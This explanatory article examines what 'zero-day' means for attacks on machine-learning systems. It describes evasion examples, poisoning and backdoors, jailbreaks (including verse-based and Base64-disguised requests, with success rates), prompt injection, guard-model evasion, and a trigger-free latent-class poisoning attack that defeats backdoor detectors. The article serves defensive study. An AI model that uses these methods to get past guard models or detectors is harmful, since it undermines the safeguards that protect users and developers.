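# Zero-day adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems: what the term means and why unknown attacks are hard to defend against

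## What do "zero-day" and "adversarial attack" mean?

A zero-day adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning system fail by a method that its defenders did not know about and had not prepared for. "Zero-day" comes from software security, where it describes a flaw that attackers use before anyone can repair it. "Adversarial attack" comes from machine learning, the branch of computing that builds programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules. Specialists disagree about how well "zero-day" suits a machine-learning system, but each term has a fairly settled meaning in its own field.

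### Zero-day flaws in software

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers never intended, such as reveal a private file or run a stranger's code. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the mistake, and an attack is the use of an exploit against a real target. A vulnerability may exist for years without anyone writing an exploit for it. Researchers also write exploits that are never used in an attack, to convince the vendor (the company that makes the program) that a flaw is real. The vendor fixes the flaw with a patch, a corrected version of the faulty code, which protects only the machines whose owners install it.

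The word "zero-day" is older than computer security. *Zero-day lexicography* (2012), a linguist's post on Language Log, uses the Oxford English Dictionary to trace it to 1929, when it meant the day set for a military attack. Software pirates were using it by 1992, when a police officer told a television reporter that their great prize was "zero day wares", programs they could offer for download on the day of release or even earlier. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, add that the name also appealed to pirates because a folder called "0day" appeared at the top of the list on a file-sharing server. The oldest clear uses for security flaws that Language Log found date from 1999 to 2001, and it remains unclear who first used the word that way. The term has since mostly stopped referring to a count of days. In 2012 journalists were still calling a flaw in Microsoft's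 browser "zero-day" after it had been in the news for almost a week.

Even within security, definitions of "zero-day" differ slightly. Bilge and Dumitras count an attack as zero-day if it exploits a vulnerability before the vulnerability is publicly disclosed. Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, define a zero-day as a vulnerability that was maliciously exploited before a patch was publicly available. A flaw first exploited after disclosure but before a patch is available therefore counts as a zero-day under Google's definition but not under Bilge and Dumitras's.

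Bilge and Dumitras describe the life of a flaw as a series of dates. A programmer introduces the bug. Attackers find it and begin to use it quietly, at date tₑ. The vendor learns of it, and somebody discloses it to the public at date t₀, usually with an entry in a public catalogue. Antivirus companies then release a way to detect the exploit, and the vendor releases a patch. The danger ends only when the last vulnerable machine has the patch. The order can vary, and in most cases nobody can establish whether the attackers or the vendor found the bug first. An attack is zero-day if tₑ comes before t₀, whatever the order of the other events.

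In one case described by Charrier and colleagues, extortionists were breaking into customers' installations of Oracle's E-Business Suite, software for running large companies, by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. Suspicious activity went back to 10 July, but Google's analysts began tracking the resulting extortion emails only in late September.

During the window, much conventional protection cannot recognize the attack. Antivirus scanners and many intrusion detectors rely on signatures, which are stored descriptions of things that analysts have already judged malicious. The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so identical files always have the same hash. The scanner computes the hash of each new file and looks it up in a list. A hash gets onto the list only after somebody has caught and examined the file, so a new file that exploits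 an unrecorded flaw matches nothing, and the scanner lets it through. Tools that do not depend on a match can do somewhat better. Bilge and Dumitras point to reputation systems, which score a file partly by how many computers already have it and so treat rare new files as suspicious.

To estimate how long such flaws stay unknown, Bilge and Dumitras worked backwards from flaws that had since become public, because unnoticed attacks can't be counted as they happen. Their study, first presented in 2012, used records that the antivirus company Symantec had gathered from 11 million computers in ordinary use. They identified malicious files that exploited the flaws, then searched the download records for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before its flaw was disclosed, they counted it as a zero-day attack. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited this way, 11 of which had no earlier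 record of zero-day use. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines, which probably helps to explain why they went unnoticed for so long. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

The two researchers advise reading their durations, including the 312-day figure, as lower bounds, because the download records began in February 2008 and an attack already under way then looks shorter than it was. Their method also missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year, among them flaws that attackers exploited through web pages or through files other than programs. Most importantly, the figure describes 2008 to 2011, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports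 that AI is now measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws.

More recent figures measure other things. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-day vulnerabilities exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) bases the figure in its title on data from the security firm Rapid7. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Moody's study in which flaws known to be exploited took a median of 87 days to patch, so a flaw can remain dangerous for months after it is disclosed.

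### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier is a learned model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate, cat or dog, or normal network traffic or intrusion. A simple spam filter, for example, first turns a message into numbers, such as counts of how often each word occurs. Each word has a weight, which is positive if the word indicates spam and negative if it indicates a legitimate message. The filter multiplies each count by the word's weight and adds up the results to get the message's score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter classifies the message as spam.

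Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2, "free" 1.5, "meeting" −1 and "agenda" −1.5. Every other word has a weight of 0, and the threshold is 2. A message offering a free prize scores 3.5, which is above the threshold, so it goes to the spam folder.

An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets those weights during training, using a large collection of messages that people have already labelled. It measures how far the filter's scores are from the right answers, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. "Prize" gets a high weight because it was common in the collection's spam and rare in its legitimate mail. If spammers later write differently, the weight stays the same until someone retrains the filter.

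An image classifier works in a similar way on a much larger scale. Its input is the brightness of every pixel. A neural network, the usual type of model for images, passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps in between, often using millions of weights. It produces one score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. In both cases, a boundary divides the space of possible inputs, with a different decision on each side, and the training data alone determined where that boundary runs.

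### Four ways to attack a learned model

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by manipulating its inputs or its training data. Many people date the subject from 2014, when researchers showed that changes too small to see could fool deep neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates it from 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed the same soon afterwards.

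The invented filter above has exactly this weakness. If the sender adds the words "meeting" and "agenda" to the free-prize message, the score falls from 3.5 to 1 and the message lands in the inbox. The altered message is an evasion example: an input that someone has changed so that a trained model misclassifies it. Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and d for the change. Then x + d is an evasion example if

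f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where d lies in S,

and S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The definition assumes that f classified x correctly and that the correct answer has stayed the same. For images the plus sign is literal, since d is a list of small amounts to add to the pixels; for text it stands loosely for an edit.

Without the condition on d, the formula would mean almost nothing, because anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. In research on images, S often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than some small amount ε, so that a person still sees the same picture. A typical evasion example is a cat photograph with imperceptibly altered pixels that a classifier labels "toaster". The perturbation set of x consists of all the altered versions x + d that S permits. In other fields, the limits come from the attacker's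 purposes. Spam has to stay readable, and, as Biggio and Roli note, a malicious program disguised to evade a detector must still do its damage when it runs.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data or the training process, which leaves a fault in the finished model. For example, a prankster might keep reporting a harmless gardening newsletter as spam until the next version of the filter learns to block it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, also describes a subtler variety called a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern, such as a small square of white pixels, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

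The remaining two attacks concern language models, the learned models behind chatbots. A language model generates text by repeatedly scoring possible next pieces of text and choosing one. Its developer usually trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a developer trained a puzzle assistant never to reveal crossword solutions, a user who gets the whole solution by asking for a story in which a character reads it aloud has jailbroken the assistant.

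In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that a model reads on somebody's behalf, and the model follows that text as if it were an instruction. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a recipe page might add a joke about penguins because the page contains a hidden instruction to do so. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to applications that join untrusted text to the developer's trusted instructions. The model receives both as one stretch of text. They call the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection, and they also recognise a "direct" kind that the user types in. Reserving "prompt injection" for planted text helps distinguish it from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker rather than the victim. Prompt injection can do more harm when the model works as an agent, meaning that it can also take actions such as browsing the web or running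 commands on a computer.

### Threat models and measures

Whether a defence works depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For the spam filter, it might be that the sender wants an advertisement to reach the inbox, does not know the weights but can send test messages to a private account, and can add up to ten words but not delete any. The limit of ten added words defines the perturbation set.

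Biggio and Roli's framework uses the same elements. The attacker's goal may be to get a particular input past the system, to make the system useless for legitimate users, or to extract private information from it. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", which means knowing everything about the system, including the trained weights, to "black-box", which means only being able to send inputs and see the outputs. They point out that even a black-box attacker knows something, because a good deal about the data can be inferred from the system's purpose. As for ability, some attackers can change the training data, while others can change only the inputs to the finished model.

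An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers did this in the 2000s. When filters became good at analysing text, spammers put their messages into images. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random noise to the images so that the software could not read them. Vassilev and colleagues recommend including adaptive attacks in every serious test of a defence, because researchers have often tested their defences against weak attackers and then seen stronger ones break them.

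One common defence is a guard model, a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs. It may check a user's prompt before the chatbot processes it, or the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. A guard model is usually a classifier itself, with scores and a threshold, so an attacker can try to evade it too.

A guard model, like any other detector, has a detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input generally raises both. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Even with a small false-positive rate, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% examines a million network connections a day, of which 100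 are attacks. It catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the result they wanted. It can differ a good deal from the share of attacks that a detector misses, because an attack may get past the detector and still fail against the model behind it. It also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a single prompt works 2% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who can try a hundred times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

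## Which attacks on a learned model count as zero-day, and how do they differ from known ones?

Both software definitions of "zero-day" depend on a date, either when someone discloses a flaw or when a vendor releases a patch. A learned model rarely has either date. Machine-learning researchers use the term anyway, but for several quite different things, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

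### How researchers use the term

In much of the literature, the learned model is used to detect attacks and is not their target. A network intrusion detector, for example, examines network traffic and raises an alarm when a connection resembles an attack. Guo (2023), in *A review of machine learning-based zero-day attack detection*, surveyed detectors built to catch zero-day attacks in this way. No signatures exist in advance for such attacks, but a learned model can pick up statistical regularities that attacks share, and a new attack may share them too. Guo found the existing detectors lacking in accuracy, recall (the detection rate) and consistency across attack types. The zero-day attacks in this work exploit ordinary programs on the network, and the attacker may not know that a learned model is among the defences.

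Testing such a detector requires attacks it has not met, and real ones are scarce by definition. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) describes a common substitute, which is to leave whole classes of attack out of the training data and measure how well the detector catches them. This score is called the "Zero-day Detection Rate". Here "zero-day" means absent from one particular training set. People had already recorded and labelled all of these attacks, so they are held-out known attacks that stand in for unknown ones. The detectors coped with most of the held-out classes but did badly on some sophisticated attacks whose traffic differed markedly from the rest. Those are probably the closest in the data to truly new attacks.

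Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, also reserves the term for attack families absent from training, but notes two competing uses among intrusion-detection researchers. Some call a new evasive variant of a known attack a "zero-day adversarial attack". Others create artificial attacks from known ones, for instance with a generative model trained on malware records, and use them as substitutes for zero-day attacks. One reason to keep these uses apart is that, in Zaro's experiments, detectors that withstood altered versions of known attacks still missed many attacks from held-out families.

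The broadest use of the term covers practically any attack on a model. In *Exploring Zero-Day Attacks on Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms*, a 2024 conference paper, Kovářová starts from the usual software definition, a flaw that attackers discovered before the manufacturer knew about it. She then sorts zero-day attacks on learned models into data poisoning, adversarial inputs and model stealing, in which an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy. Her examples of existing research include a 2013 study of poisoning attacks on support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

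These categories do not fit her initial definition, because researchers had published on all of them for years. One of her tables lists standard evasion algorithms by name and date under the heading "commonly known adversarial examples", and a defender can look those up and prepare for them. She may mean that any given model could have vulnerabilities of each type that its owner has not yet found, but then "zero-day" adds little to "adversarial attack". Her list of defences is similarly loose. Detecting anomalous inputs and monitoring a model in operation might help against an unfamiliar attack, but federated learning (training a model across separate collections of data without pooling them) and differential privacy (adding noise so that outputs reveal less about individuals) mainly protect the privacy of the training data.

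Using AI to find zero-day flaws in software is also a different subject, though it shares most of the vocabulary. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which identified thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other software. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg for 16. Such work uses the learned model as a tool, and its target is a conventional program whose faulty code somebody can find and rewrite.

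### Is the novelty in the flaw or in the behaviour?

Jibunoh and two colleagues suspected that research on intrusion detectors had misunderstood the term "zero-day". Many detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, which suits zero-day attacks only if those attacks behave unusually. The researchers went through records of real incidents to see whether they do.

They assembled 42 incidents from public sources, covering about four years, and traced how the attackers got in and what was new about each incident. They added two existing catalogues. Google's Project Zero had recorded 380 zero-day flaws between 2014 and 2025, and ZERO-DAY.cz, a database run by the company Cybersecurity Help, had 892 going back to 2006. After they removed duplicates, 937 flaws remained. They concluded that the novelty lay in the vulnerability, not in what the attackers did with it.

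Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used component that records a program's events in a log. When a log entry contained a certain kind of reference, Log4j could look up information on another computer. Attackers who could get their own text into the log could therefore make the program fetch and run their code. Attackers have long aimed to run code on other people's machines, but nobody had recognised that a logging component offered a way to do it, although the flaw had been there for more than eight years.

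The researchers draw two criteria from cases like this. The vulnerability must be a previously unknown flaw in hardware, firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) or other software, and there must be evidence that someone discovered and exploited it before the vendor or the public knew about it. A new technique that exploits a known flaw does not qualify. The researchers accuse many papers on learned intrusion detectors of overstating their results, because flagging odd behaviour does not prove that a detector can catch a zero-day attack. Some famous flaws, such as Heartbleed, allowed attacks that looked statistically normal.

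The evidence is narrower than the total of 937 records suggests. Both large catalogues include only software vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before disclosure, so every entry involves a vulnerability by definition. The finding about behaviour rests mostly on the 42 incidents that the researchers examined themselves. They also note that no learned intrusion detector reportedly spotted Log4Shell in the eight years before its disclosure, but a detector that examines traffic could have caught it only if someone was exploiting it then. The researchers do not pursue a more hopeful implication of the finding about behaviour. If attackers mostly do familiar things once they are inside a system, a detector trained on familiar attacks may catch them at that stage without any information about the flaw.

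Still, their distinction matters for attacks on the model itself, because their criteria, strictly applied, would exclude nearly all such attacks. An evasion example usually exploits no unknown flaw in hardware, firmware or software. The program that runs the classifier works as its programmers intended, but the classifier gives the wrong answer.

### A known weakness with no faulty line

A broader definition of "vulnerability" deals with part of this difficulty. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines it as any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. For example, if the developer of a puzzle assistant forbids it to reveal solutions and a user can talk it into revealing one, the assistant has a vulnerability even if its code is correct.

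It is much harder to say when such a vulnerability is unknown. In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, published a notice about neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step way of reducing the loss. It treated evasion of all such networks as a single vulnerability in the algorithm. According to CERT/CC, given an input x, an attacker can find another input x′, less than some small distance ε away, that the network puts in a different category. This is too strong if it means every ε, however small, because a network's scores ordinarily change gradually, and a tiny enough change to x leaves the category the same unless x lies exactly on a boundary. But the distance needed is often too small for a person to care about. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, finding x′ took between seconds and weeks on ordinary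 computers.

Unlike a normal notice, this one lists no affected vendors, because the problem isn't specific to any product, and it gives a severity score of 0 with none of the underlying ratings filled in. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which adds evasion examples to the training data, along with the usual layers of protection around any program.

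The weakness was not new in 2020 either. It had been known in linear spam filters since 2004, and Biggio and Roli describe how they and their colleagues extended the attack to more complex models in 2013. Against a linear filter, an attacker can tell from the weights which words to add. In a neural network, the effect of changing one input number depends on all the others, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. For each input number, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's score would change if that number went up slightly. The attacker moves the input a little in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recomputes the gradient and repeats, staying within the allowed changes, until the model confidently gives the wrong answer.

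Whether an evasion attack is zero-day depends on what counts as the flaw. If the flaw is that neural networks can be fooled, every evasion example since 2013 exploits a known flaw, so none is zero-day. If each misclassified input is a separate flaw, almost every evasion example is zero-day, because nobody had seen that exact input before. Neither definition helps a defender decide what to prepare for. Spring and colleagues faced a similar choice when they asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws got entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They had to work through the question separately for flaws in learning algorithms and flaws in individual trained models.

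In software security, too, an attack can be zero-day even when it exploits a familiar kind of flaw. Programmers have understood buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than that memory can hold, for decades. Yet memory corruption, the general class that includes them, accounts for about 71% of the flaws that Jibunoh and colleagues studied. The attacks on those flaws were still zero-day because no defender knew that a particular version of a particular product contained one. Each flaw has its own location in the code, which distinguishes it from other flaws, and a patch fixes it.

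A flaw in a trained network has no specific location that can be fixed on its own. The network's decisions come from all its weights together, and retraining it to get one input right may change its decisions on many others. Defenders can instead study a method of producing evasion examples, use it to produce thousands more, train on them and measure how many still work. A defence that works against some of these examples will usually work against many of the rest. The method is therefore the natural unit for deciding whether an attack on a model is new, rather than the single input or the general weakness.

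### Known and unknown unknowns

Biggio and Roli draw a related distinction by looking at the model, using terms borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. They observe that machine learning developed around closed problems, in which the designer knows the possible states of the world in advance. For example, a classifier for ten kinds of animal will receive new photographs, but only of those ten kinds. Such inputs are known unknowns, because the designer cannot list them but can describe them and collect a representative sample.

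Attackers can also use unknown unknowns, which are inputs of a kind that the designer did not foresee. A model may misclassify these with high confidence because it was not trained to be less confident about them. Biggio and Roli give zero-day attacks in computer security as the standard example. They recommend that designers imagine attacks, simulate them and build countermeasures before the system goes into use, but they concede that this approach has a limit. Designers can simulate only attacks that somebody has already thought of, and those are known unknowns.

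On this view, an evasion example within a stated perturbation set is a known unknown. The defender does not know which pixels the attacker will change, but has stated that none will change by more than ε. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the photographed object produces an example outside that set.

The same distinction explains why sellers and critics of "zero-day detectors" can disagree about the same product. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) argues in one section that no such detector exists. It treats a learned model as a kind of weighted signature, which generalises well to variations on old attacks. The model will therefore detect many new attacks if "new" covers any sample that an attacker can make, because most of these are variations. But it cannot recognise an attack as malicious if the attack is unknown to it in every respect, for instance because the attack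 depends on a feature that the model does not measure. A spam filter that counts words cannot detect an advertisement sent as a picture, because it measures only text.

The argument is right that the claim means little until somebody defines "new", but its second half goes too far if it covers every attack with an unfamiliar feature. Most attacks are unfamiliar in some respects and ordinary in others. For example, a message with a picture in it may still have a suspicious subject line.

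### A definition relative to a defender and a date

An attack is zero-day for a given defender on a given date if it exploits a weakness or uses a method that the defender did not then know about and had no specific countermeasure for. An attack is known if the defender has examples of it and can train on them, test against them or block the attack.

The same attack can therefore be zero-day for one company and known to another. If a developer's testers discover a jailbreak and tell nobody outside the company, the attack is known to the developer but still zero-day for a customer running an older copy of the model or a rival with a similar one. Publishing a method also turns it from a zero-day attack into a known one, though the method itself stays the same.

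An attack can also be new to a model but already known to its defender. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the word "unseen" to jailbreak types missing from a guard model's training, and one of its examples disguises requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. Base64 is much older than today's language models, and prompts in this form were hardly new to anyone who worked on jailbreaks. Every experiment with held-out attacks has the same limitation, because researchers can't entirely ignore what they know about an attack when they choose what the detector should measure, even if they exclude that attack from the training data.

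One objection to defining "zero-day" relative to the defender's knowledge is that a company that never reads the research could describe every attack on it as zero-day. Negligence should therefore be judged by what a competent defender could have known from public sources at the time. For predicting whether an attack will succeed, only the defender's actual preparation matters, so a published attack that nobody on the defending side has read about is as dangerous as an unpublished one.

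The definition also drops Jibunoh and colleagues' requirement of evidence that somebody exploited the flaw before disclosure. Most published attacks on learned models come from researchers who demonstrated them, and many may never have been used against a victim. These demonstrations still show how a defence would have performed against a previously unseen method, but not how often criminals use such methods. No catalogue comparable to Project Zero's appears to exist for attacks on models.

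Both halves of the definition are necessary. A defender may know that a weakness exists and have no remedy, as with the flaw in CERT/CC's notice. This is a known, unsolved problem, not a zero-day attack. A general precaution may also stop an attack that nobody anticipated. For example, a mail service that converts every attachment to plain text will defeat some attacks that its engineers have never heard of, and those attacks are zero-day even though they failed.

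### Five levels of novelty

Unknown attacks range from a slight variation on an old one to an attack on something that nobody thought of as part of the system. Their novelty can be graded by how much of the defender's preparation still applies. Most of this scale comes from the formula for evasion, f(x + d) ≠ f(x) with d in the set S of allowed changes. An attack may be new in the particular d, the procedure for finding d, the set S, the way that f fails, or the part of the system it targets, if the formula leaves that part out.

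The table applies this to the word-counting spam filter, whose defender assumed that a spammer can send test messages and add at most ten words.

| What is new | Example | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A spammer adds a different handful of harmless words | Almost everything except a list of exact messages |
| The method of making inputs | A program sends test messages and works out which ten words lower the score most | The limit of ten words, and any defence that holds for every message within it |
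| The kind of allowed change | The spammer moves the advertisement into an image | Only defences that do not depend on the words |
| The weakness | Pranksters report harmless newsletters as spam, so the next version of the filter learns to block them | Little, because tests with altered messages cannot reveal tampered training data |
| The system component | The mail service adds an assistant that drafts replies, and a message contains instructions for it | Nothing designed for the filter alone |

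A new input alone does not make an attack zero-day, because the defender knew the method and could have produced similar inputs. Everything further down the table can qualify. Jibunoh and colleagues' criteria are stricter and would exclude a new method or a new kind of change if the underlying weakness was known. If new jailbreaks mostly recombine old ones, as some researchers argue, then most are new methods and very few exploit new weaknesses.

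The levels measure how outdated the defender's preparation has become, not how much damage the attack does. A trivial variant of an old jailbreak can cause serious harm if the original was never properly fixed, and an attack on a new component may achieve nothing useful to the attacker.

How an attack is classified also depends on how broadly the defender described the attacker. CERT/CC's notice mentions a March 2019 demonstration in which stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes on a closed course. In January 2020, researchers got similar results with projected images, which a drone could project. Projection was a new kind of change for a defender who had assumed that the attacker may put stickers on the road, but only a new method for one who had assumed that the attacker may alter how the road looks. The broader description would have been more useful, but defending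 against everything it covers is much harder.

The scale leaves out one case that occurs in practice. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that the security company Sangfor runs for real customers, and identifies the two things that get past it most often. One is a new jailbreak technique, where the form of the request is unfamiliar. The other is a harmful subject that the guard model never learned about, such as requests for help in running gambling. These requests are phrased in an ordinary way, so a filter that looks for strange or disguised text will not flag them. The user need not have done anything clever or even known that there was a guard, so it is doubtful whether this is an attack at all. The result is much the same for the people who maintain the guard, but the remedy is different. They have to decide what else the guard should refuse, because work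 on disguised requests will not help.

### What the defender of a known attack has in hand

In practice, known and zero-day attacks differ in what defenders already have to counter them. For a known attack, defenders may have recorded examples, a test, a filter and a fix, which usually arrive in roughly that order.

Defenders can add examples of a known attack to the training data or derive signatures from them. With a test, a program that generates the attack afresh, they can measure the attack success rate on each new version of the model. CERT/CC's notice points to free software libraries, including Cleverhans and Foolbox, that contain ready-made versions of popular evasion attacks. A filter blocks or flags inputs that resemble the attack. No such examples, tests or filters exist for a zero-day attack, so the defender depends on whatever general protection was already in place.

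Learned models differ most from ordinary software in how hard their flaws are to fix. Spring and colleagues separate a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or reduces its effects. A patch for a buffer overflow is a fix, whereas filtering a model's inputs is only a mitigation. Adversarial training is also a mitigation in effect, since CERT/CC credits it with making attacks significantly harder but not with ruling them out. In other software, programmers can sometimes fix a flawed algorithm by replacing it. When researchers showed that they could produce two different files with the same MD5 hash, every program that depended on MD5 for security was affected, but programmers could switch to a better hash function. A neural network trained by gradient descent has no obvious replacement.

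A software vendor who learns of a zero-day flaw can normally fix it, at least on machines whose owners install the patch. The owner of a learned model who learns of a zero-day attack gets examples to work with and some hope of making the attack less reliable. Knowing about an attack therefore helps in both cases, but a known attack on a learned model may still work.

### Hard cases

A new input produced by a published method is a known attack. This is the most common case and the easiest to classify. Automated jailbreak tools generate a prompt, observe the model's response, modify the prompt and try again. Each run may produce text that nobody has written before, and a filter that matches exact strings will miss it, as a hash-based scanner misses a program with one altered byte. But only the input is new, because the defender could have downloaded the same tool and run it.

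A patient attacker can still succeed with a known attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified it as one. The models resisted most of the attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from adaptive methods that kept revising the prompt.

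Harmful requests written as verse are harder to classify as zero-day or known. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tried 20 hand-written poems once each on 25 models from nine providers and had three other language models judge the answers. On average, 62% of the attempts produced an unsafe answer. The rate was 100% for one of Google's models and 0% for the smallest of OpenAI's. They then had a language model convert 1,200 harmful requests from a standard collection into verse. The attack success rate rose from 8.08% for the plain versions to 43.07% for the poems. This larger experiment better measures the effect of verse because they tested the same requests in both forms, although one model wrote all of its poems from a single set of instructions.

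The researchers describe verse as a form of stylistic obfuscation, a family of jailbreaks that others had already named, and do not claim to have found a new weakness, despite the size of the effect. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up, attributes the effect mainly to mismatched generalisation, which other researchers had identified in 2023. A language model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can interpret harmful requests in some forms that it has not learned to refuse.

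Both the weakness and the idea of exploiting it through style were already known. Verse was a new method of making inputs for developers who already tested requests rewritten in various styles, and a new kind of change for those who tested only plain prose. It could be zero-day for either group in November 2025, but once the paper was out it was a known attack for anyone who read it. The results by provider fit the idea that novelty depends on the defender. Verse raised the success rate by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and by 3 for Anthropic's. The reason is unclear from these figures. Anthropic may have trained its models on something similar, or their refusals may have carried over to a style they had not been trained on.

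The latent-class attack of June 2026 poisons the training data without using a trigger, the pattern that sets off the wrong answer in many backdoor attacks. Many backdoor detectors search for that pattern. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) took examples from outside the classifier's intended categories and added them to the training data, labeled as one of those categories. For example, if a system that admits staff and turns away strangers is trained on photographs of an outsider labeled as an employee, it will let that outsider in without anyone wearing or carrying anything special.

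The researchers tested this on two collections of small photographs, each with ten categories. For each ordered pair of categories, they trained a model with all the images of the first category relabelled as the second, which gave 90 poisoned models per collection. These models put new images from the relabelled category into the attacker's chosen category 93.4% of the time on the first collection and 77.2% on the second. Their accuracy on legitimate images was only slightly lower than that of clean models (93.0% against 93.5% on the first collection, and 72.6% against 74.0% on the second), so an owner who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

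Existing backdoor detectors did poorly. Detectors are usually scored by area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a detector that always ranks poisoned models as more suspicious than clean ones and about 0.5 for guessing. Two established detectors scored between 0.36 and 0.60. (Scores could fall below 0.5 partly because the researchers gave credit only when the detector also identified the right category.) Yang and colleagues' own detector scored 0.89 and 0.77. It searches for an input that the model confidently assigns to a known category, even though the model's internal representation of that input resembles none of the known categories. A clean model should have no such input, but a poisoned one has a hidden category that the search can find.

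Biggio and Roli trace poisoning back to at least 2006, and mislabelled training data are older. The latent-class attack changes the kind of manipulation a defender has to consider, so it belongs with new kinds of allowed change. A defence designed around earlier attacks may search for triggers, which is of little use when there is no trigger. The experiments are limited evidence of a practical threat, because the attacker controlled the labels of an entire category and the detection scores depend on only ten clean models per collection. The paper also presented a partial countermeasure, so defenders who read it learned of the attack and the remedy at the same time.

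An ordinary bug in the server that runs a model may be zero-day in the strictest sense but have nothing to do with learning. Spring and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building and running neural networks. Existing practice handles such bugs easily. The flaw gets an entry in the public catalogue, the maintainers release a corrected version, and users install it. If attackers had exploited the flaw first, Jibunoh and colleagues' criteria would apply without adjustment.

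Exploiting the bug is also an adversarial attack if it makes the learned model fail through its input. For example, an attacker might send an image built to corrupt the server's memory and so change the classifier's answer. Using the bug to steal a customer database is only an attack on the computer running the model. If the defender had studied only the classifier, the image attack comes through a new system component, and no training of the classifier would have prevented it. It is also the only case here with a proper fix, which is to correct the faulty code.

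## Why does protection against known attacks not carry over to unknown ones?

Training a model on examples of an attack usually makes it better at resisting that attack, but the improvement tends not to extend much further. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes most defences as tied to one predefined threat and much less effective outside it. This is largely because the training minimises the model's error on the examples it is given, which don't include unknown attacks.

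### What the training minimises

Let A be the perturbation set that the defender knows about, so that A(x) contains the input x and every altered version of it that the known attacks could produce. Write y for the correct answer and L for the loss. Adversarial training looks for the model f that minimises

average over training examples (x, y) of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′), y) ].

For each training example, the inner part of the formula gives the model's loss on the altered version where it does worst. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of these losses over all the examples. If the average falls close to zero, hardly any change in A fools the model on the training examples.

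Suppose a new attack turns x into x″, which is not in A(x) or in the set for any other training example. The quantity that training minimises then does not include the loss on x″, however large that loss is. Two models can therefore have the same training loss and give opposite answers on x″.

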